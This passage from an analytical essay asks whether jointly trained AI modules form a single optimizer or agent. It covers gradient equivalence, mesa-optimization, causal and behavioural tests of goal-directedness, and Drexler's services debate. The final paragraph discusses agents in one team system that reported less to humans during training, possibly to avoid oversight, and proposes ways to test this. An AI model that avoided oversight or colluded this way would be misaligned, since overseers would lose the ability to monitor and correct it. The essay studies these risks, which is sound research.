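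| Upgrade an encoder but keep its old partner | Train the new encoder against the old partner | New information may not fit the old vectors |
| Improve modules that need different tuning methods | Learned local rewards | May encourage role drift |
| Keep a prompted language model in its role | Role Anchor, plus a direct check of the role | Can cost much of the accuracy gain, and may not make the module replaceable |

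## Judging whether the trained system is one optimizer

Freezing a module or giving it labels of its own changes which scores shape it. These choices therefore affect whether a jointly trained system still counts as several optimizers or has become one. People who ask about this may have any of three things in mind:

- How many scores shaped the weights?
- How many procedures updated the weights?
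- Does the finished system choose its actions for their effect on some goal?

Whether a system's parts were trained together doesn't determine whether the trained system is one optimizer. The two multipliers learned from one score, but after training they only multiply. A chess program can combine two separately trained networks with a hand-written search and still choose every move to try to win.

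### Why counting procedures settles little

Let J be the system's score, and let θ_A and θ_B be the weights of modules A and B. A single optimizer computes the slope of J for every weight and moves them all at once:

(θ_A, θ_B) ← (θ_A, θ_B) + η × (∂J/∂θ_A, ∂J/∂θ_B)

where η is the step size. Now suppose each module has its own optimizer, and both use the same score:

θ_A ← θ_A + η × ∂J/∂θ_A

θ_B ← θ_B + η × ∂J/∂θ_B

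If both modules compute their gradients before either updates its weights, updating them separately is the same calculation as updating them together. Nobody could tell from the resulting weights whether one program or two had made the changes.

In the multiplier example, take a = 1, b = 2, an input of 1 and a target of 6. The slopes of the loss are −16 for a and −8 for b, so a step of 0.01 gives a = 1.16 and b = 2.08 under either arrangement. If the modules take turns, B computes its slope after A has moved and ends at about 2.085. This difference shrinks with the square of the step size, so with very small steps, taking turns follows almost the same path. But if both modules jump straight to the weight that would fix the error on its own, a becomes 3 and b becomes 6, and the system multiplies by 18 instead of 6.

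Saying that one optimizer produced a system can also mean very little. If two companies train unrelated modules on unrelated losses, they lower the sum of those losses, just as a single optimizer for the sum would. It is more useful to check whether one module's slope depends on the other module's weights. A's slope contains b because both multipliers train on the final output, and it would not contain b if each multiplier had its own target.

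### When modules sample their outputs

Peshkin, Kim and colleagues (2000), in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, proved the same equivalence for REINFORCE. In their setting, several agents each see part of the situation, choose actions at random from their own probabilities, and receive a common reward. Given what the agents see, their choices are independent, so the logarithm of a joint action's probability again splits into one term per agent. For two agents with observations o₁ and o₂, the slope for agent 1's weights is

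∂/∂θ₁ [ln p₁(a₁ | o₁) + ln p₂(a₂ | o₂)] = ∂ ln p₁(a₁ | o₁)/∂θ₁

The second term disappears because agent 2's probabilities don't depend on agent 1's weights. Each agent can multiply its own slope by the common reward and make exactly the update that a central optimizer would make, without knowing what the others did. However, the agents must learn at the same time.

The central optimizer in this theorem can only find policies in which the agents choose independently. Peshkin and colleagues illustrate this with a meal that should be vodka and pickles 10% of the time and milk and cereal otherwise. If one agent picks the drink and another picks the food, each with the right frequency, 18% of meals are mismatched. A message from one agent to the other would prevent the mismatches, since the message would become part of what the second agent sees.

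Nor does a common gradient make the agents coordinate well. In one test problem, the first agent could take a safe reward of 5 or enter a state where matching actions earned 10 and mismatched ones lost 10. While the second agent acts at random, the safe choice is better. But if the first agent always makes the safe choice, the second never learns to settle on an action. A central optimizer faces the same trap because it takes the same steps. (In ten runs, training usually drifted toward the safe choice at first but eventually reached an average reward close to 10.)

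The equivalence changes or fails in several common arrangements. If A takes larger steps than B, small steps still improve the same score, but the modules may end up with a different convention. In the first multiplier run, equal steps led to a = 2 and b = 3. With A's steps ten times as large as B's, the same starting values would have led to about a = 2.53 and b = 2.37. A frozen module has a step size of zero, so it keeps what it learned under an earlier objective while the rest of the system is trained on the new score.

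When roles share one set of weights, as in Avalon-M1, the second term in the formula is no longer zero. The update is then the sum of the roles' gradients, and the roles can't have independent optimizers.

Local rewards can make a bigger difference. If a local reward depends only on a module's own weights, it can be added to the common score, and the modules still train as one optimizer of the total. But suppose module A has a single weight a and reward ab, while module B has a single weight b and reward −ab. Following the slope of its own reward, A changes a in proportion to b, and B changes b in proportion to −a. From a = 1 and b = 0, very small steps move the weights around a circle and back to the start. A score that rose at every step couldn't return to its starting value, so no single objective describes this training.

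### Being trained by an optimizer and being one

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines a system as an optimizer if its algorithm searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap doesn't search for anything. The paper calls the procedure that sets a network's weights the base optimizer, and a network that learns to run its own search a mesa-optimizer.

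Joint training is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to pursue a goal. Like the bottle cap, the trained multipliers are a product of optimization but don't optimize anything themselves. One optimizer chose both weights, but the finished system only multiplies by 6, and it still returns 6x if the target changes to 12x after training. A system whose parts were trained separately can still optimize at run time, as the chess program shows.

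To explain when training might produce a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model. Let P be the total optimization effort in training, measured in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates. The system will face N situations, each of which needs a different policy. If the trained system does x bits of search in each situation, and building that ability costs f(x) bits of training, the total effort applied to each situation is

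(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 100 and f(x) is x². The best value of x is then 1 bit with two situations, 5 bits with ten, and 10 bits with twenty, at which point all the training effort goes into building the search. These numbers are invented, and the model is only a sketch, but it shows why the paper suggests that many services with narrow tasks might be less likely to contain mesa-optimizers than one general system. By the same reasoning, learned search is more likely in a shared policy than in a set of small modules, because one set of weights has to handle every role's situations.

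Researchers have since found evidence of learned search in networks trained by reinforcement learning to play Sokoban without a built-in planner. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes plans decoded from such a network's internal state that connected particular boxes to particular targets, often very early in a game. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that such plans causally influence the network's behavior.

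*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) makes the strongest claim, concluding that agentic mesa-optimizers exist after describing a planning process and a learned value function inside a Sokoban network. It also reports that earlier probes had picked up some signals that only correlated with the plan, and it leaves the question open for modern AI agents. All three papers studied single networks playing one game, so they show that learned search is possible but don't connect it to the joint training of modules.

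### A causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently, provided it could learn of the change. This distinguishes an engineer who makes a plug for a pipe from a rock that happens to block the pipe just as well. If the pipe were wider, the engineer would have made a different plug, but the rock would be the same size.

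Engineers could apply this test to a module by changing what the next module does with its output, repeating the training, and comparing the outputs on the same inputs. A perception module that only describes the scene should give the same output either way. MIND-Stack's original pose network would pass because it was trained on true positions, but the network trained on driving error probably wouldn't. In the earlier example, that network was in effect making a steering decision when it exaggerated the car's offset to make up for a weak controller, and training with a better controller would not have encouraged this.

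Another check is whether a module's task is part of its training objective or only a means to the system's goal. If engineers cut the link between retrieved passages and the final answer, a retriever that learns only from answers would stop adapting, but one with its own labelled passages would keep learning because relevance is part of its objective.

The result depends on whether the test includes the training process. According to Kenton and colleagues, reinforcement learning together with the policy it produces is an agent, but the finished policy generally isn't, because its weights are frozen and it can't adapt. A language model with frozen weights, however, can read in its prompt that a tool now works differently and change its plan. Assessors therefore need to apply the test both with retraining and within a single run.

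This method has trouble counting agents that share a goal. When a human and a robot assistant have the same utility function, the algorithm treats them as one agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as an error. A team trained on one reward also breaks the assumption that different agents have different goals, so the algorithm could count the team as one agent just because its members share a reward.

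The number of agents an assessor finds also depends on how detailed a model of the system they use. In an actor-critic system, the actor chooses actions by following the critic's predictions of reward. A detailed model shows two agents, a critic that tries to predict accurately and an actor that tries to follow those predictions. A coarser model shows one agent that tries to influence its surroundings to get reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate. But in a third model, which left out the actor's agency, the system seemed to have no incentive to influence its surroundings. An assessor who examines modules one at a time could make a similar mistake and miss what they do together.

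*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) goes further and argues that whether a system counts as an agent always depends on where the observer draws its boundary and which causal variables they choose. Some boundaries are still more useful than others. For example, if a company can replace or shut down only the whole system, the boundary around the whole system is the one that matters when deciding whether to do so.

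### Measuring goals from behavior

Repeating the training can be expensive, so some researchers look for goals in a system's behavior. The measure proposed by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, depends on how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal. For a single decision with n possible actions, it is

goal-directedness = maximum over β of the average of [ln π_β(action) − ln(1/n)]

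Here π_β is a policy that favors actions with higher expected utility, and β sets how strongly. The second term subtracts the result of guessing at random. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and heads toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two choices.

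The goal-directedness score depends heavily on which outcomes the assessor chooses. Any deterministic system can get the maximum score for producing its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes tells us little. An assessor who doesn't measure the relevant outcome can also miss a goal. Scores can also be low when a goal is easy to reach. In a small grid world, optimal policies scored lower as the target area grew, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it.

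A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues implies that if a search module can influence the answer only through the passages it finds, its measured goal-directedness toward the passages (together with the question) will be at least as high as toward the answer. A high score for the passages therefore doesn't show that the module is indifferent to the answer.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) takes a similar approach, comparing how likely a policy is under two ways of generating policies, one more goal-directed than the other. Behavioral measures still can't distinguish a system that searches from one that somebody designed well, such as a bottle cap.

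*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines evidence from an agent's behavior with evidence from its internal representations. The agent, a language model moving through a grid, encoded a rough map of the grid that included its own position and the goal, and its actions were broadly consistent with that map. This is better evidence of goal-directedness than success alone, although decoding the map doesn't prove that the agent used it to choose its moves.

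### The dispute over services and agents

Drexler objected to the habit of treating advanced AI as a rational agent, a model first developed for human decision makers. He argued that a system of competing services need not maximize any single utility function. He also considered end-to-end reinforcement learning compatible with bounded services, because training uses reward to update weights and the trained system need not seek that reward.

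Drexler's argument about reward is sound. A system produced by optimization need not be an optimizer itself, just as a bottle cap isn't one. His argument about competition is weaker for jointly trained systems, because a common reward removes much of the competition. He also thought collusion would be easy to prevent among systems that had different knowledge and roles, competed with one another, and faced critics with no memory of earlier exchanges. A team with shared weights, shared files and one reward lacks most of these protections.

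When Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, posted a summary of Drexler's report online in January 2019, one commenter asked why services couldn't be differentiable with respect to each other. In the example given, a language service feeds a text classifier, a keyboard's autocorrect and a translator, and all three send their errors back to improve it. The commenter conjectured that such a network of services, trained end to end, would be equivalent to some utility-maximizing agent.

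This conjecture is trivial if it means only that the trained system's behavior maximizes some utility function. Any fixed behavior does, because a utility function can give 1 for exactly that behavior and 0 for anything else. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a bottle cap is an optimizer in this sense. If the conjecture instead means that the trained system pursues a goal at run time, the two multipliers are a counterexample.

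Shah broadly agreed that services could be trained together but said the main issue would be opacity, because the shared representation would become more specialized to the services that used it and harder for people to interpret. Attempts to swap speech encoders that passed vectors failed, which supports his concern. But encoders that passed probabilities over a labelled vocabulary could still be swapped, even though gradients from the final loss had passed through that interface. Designers can therefore keep the interface between differentiable services readable by constraining it.

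Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in a 2016 essay that economic pressure would turn tools into agents anyway. An agent can act sooner than a tool that has to wait for people to follow its advice. It can also learn more by choosing which data to collect and which calculations to run, as search agents do in a modest way when they write their own queries. This pressure affects what people build, so it could lead to run-time optimizers whether or not their modules train together. Drexler wrote in 2023 that language models might make general agents easier to build than he had expected, and that people would probably build them.

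Richard Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), thought Drexler's ideas were important but doubted many of his conclusions. Part of the wider disagreement comes from how strictly people define "agent". LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* contrasts a bounded service with an agent that pursues open-ended goals over an unlimited period. Ngo's later criteria, as Kenton and colleagues summarize them, include self-awareness, planning, coherence and flexibility. By either standard, a path planner is far from an agent, even if it searches for the best path several times a second.

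### Applying the questions to three systems

| System | Scores that shaped the weights | Update procedures | Goal at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen retriever with a trained generator | A retrieval loss for one module, general pretraining and an answer loss for the other | Separate ones | No evidence beyond a search for similar passages |
| UniAD | A planning loss and labels for the other modules, after earlier perception training | One in the joint stage | A built-in search for a short path |
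| Avalon-M1 | General pretraining, then a team reward with penalties | One in the team stage | Agents work toward assigned tasks, but a separate team goal is unproven |

The frozen retriever searches millions of passages for the highest score, so it fits a literal reading of Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, though they acknowledge that no general and precise definition exists. But the score measures similarity and doesn't predict what will happen when the generator reads a passage, so the retriever isn't choosing actions for their effects. Unfreezing the retriever and training it on answers would give the modules a common objective, but wouldn't by itself give the system a goal at run time.

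A search agent that writes several queries in a row is a stronger candidate, even with the same frozen retriever. To test it, engineers could change the search tool partway through a run, for example by making long queries return nothing. If the agent found new ways to get the evidence under many unfamiliar changes like this, without retraining, the case that it pursues a goal at run time would be much stronger.

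UniAD contains a run-time optimizer that moves the planned path away from occupied space. Its engineers wrote this optimizer, so it didn't emerge from joint training, and it covers only the car's immediate path. To find out whether the learned planner also optimizes, researchers could weaken the brakes in a closed-loop simulation and see whether the car starts braking earlier without retraining. But a fixed rule that responds to a shrinking gap might produce some of the same behavior. It would be more convincing to find that the planner represents several possible paths internally, and that changing their predicted outcomes changes which path it chooses.

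The tracker needs a separate test because UniAD trains it on its own labels as well as on later modules' losses. Engineers could retrain the system with a different planner and compare the tracker's outputs. If the vehicle positions shifted to suit the planner, the tracker would be doing more than reporting where vehicles are. Even if the positions stayed the same, the planner could still be influencing the query vectors.

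The case for a single optimizer is strongest for Avalon-M1, because every role uses the same weights and gets the same advantage. Its agents also plan, use tools and work on assigned tasks over several hours. It remains unclear whether the team has a goal of its own, separate from the goals in its agents' instructions. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) warns that simple systems could inadvertently form a "super-agent" with goals that none of them has individually.

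Christian List's definition of an intentional agent is a useful standard for groups. As *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) explains, such an agent represents how things are, represents how it would like them to be, and acts on both. A team's shared files could hold both kinds of information. To test whether the team keeps to its task, researchers could replace the CEO copy halfway through with a new copy that had only those files, or give one specialist a conflicting instruction. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale on which 0 means purely reactive behavior and 3 means that a goal survives distractions or moderate disruption. The scale is for single systems, but a team that kept to its task through both changes would have a good claim to a score of about 3.

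Even that result could mean only that the team was following its instructions well. Evidence of an independent goal would have to include behavior that the instructions don't explain, such as teams on unrelated tasks all seeking extra computing power they didn't need. The decline in reports to humans during Avalon-M1's training isn't enough, because the agents may share a reason to avoid oversight or may only have lost the habit of contacting outsiders. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by making reports helpful to the assigned task. Agents that had only lost the habit should start reporting again after a reminder, while agents with a shared reason to avoid oversight might stay silent.
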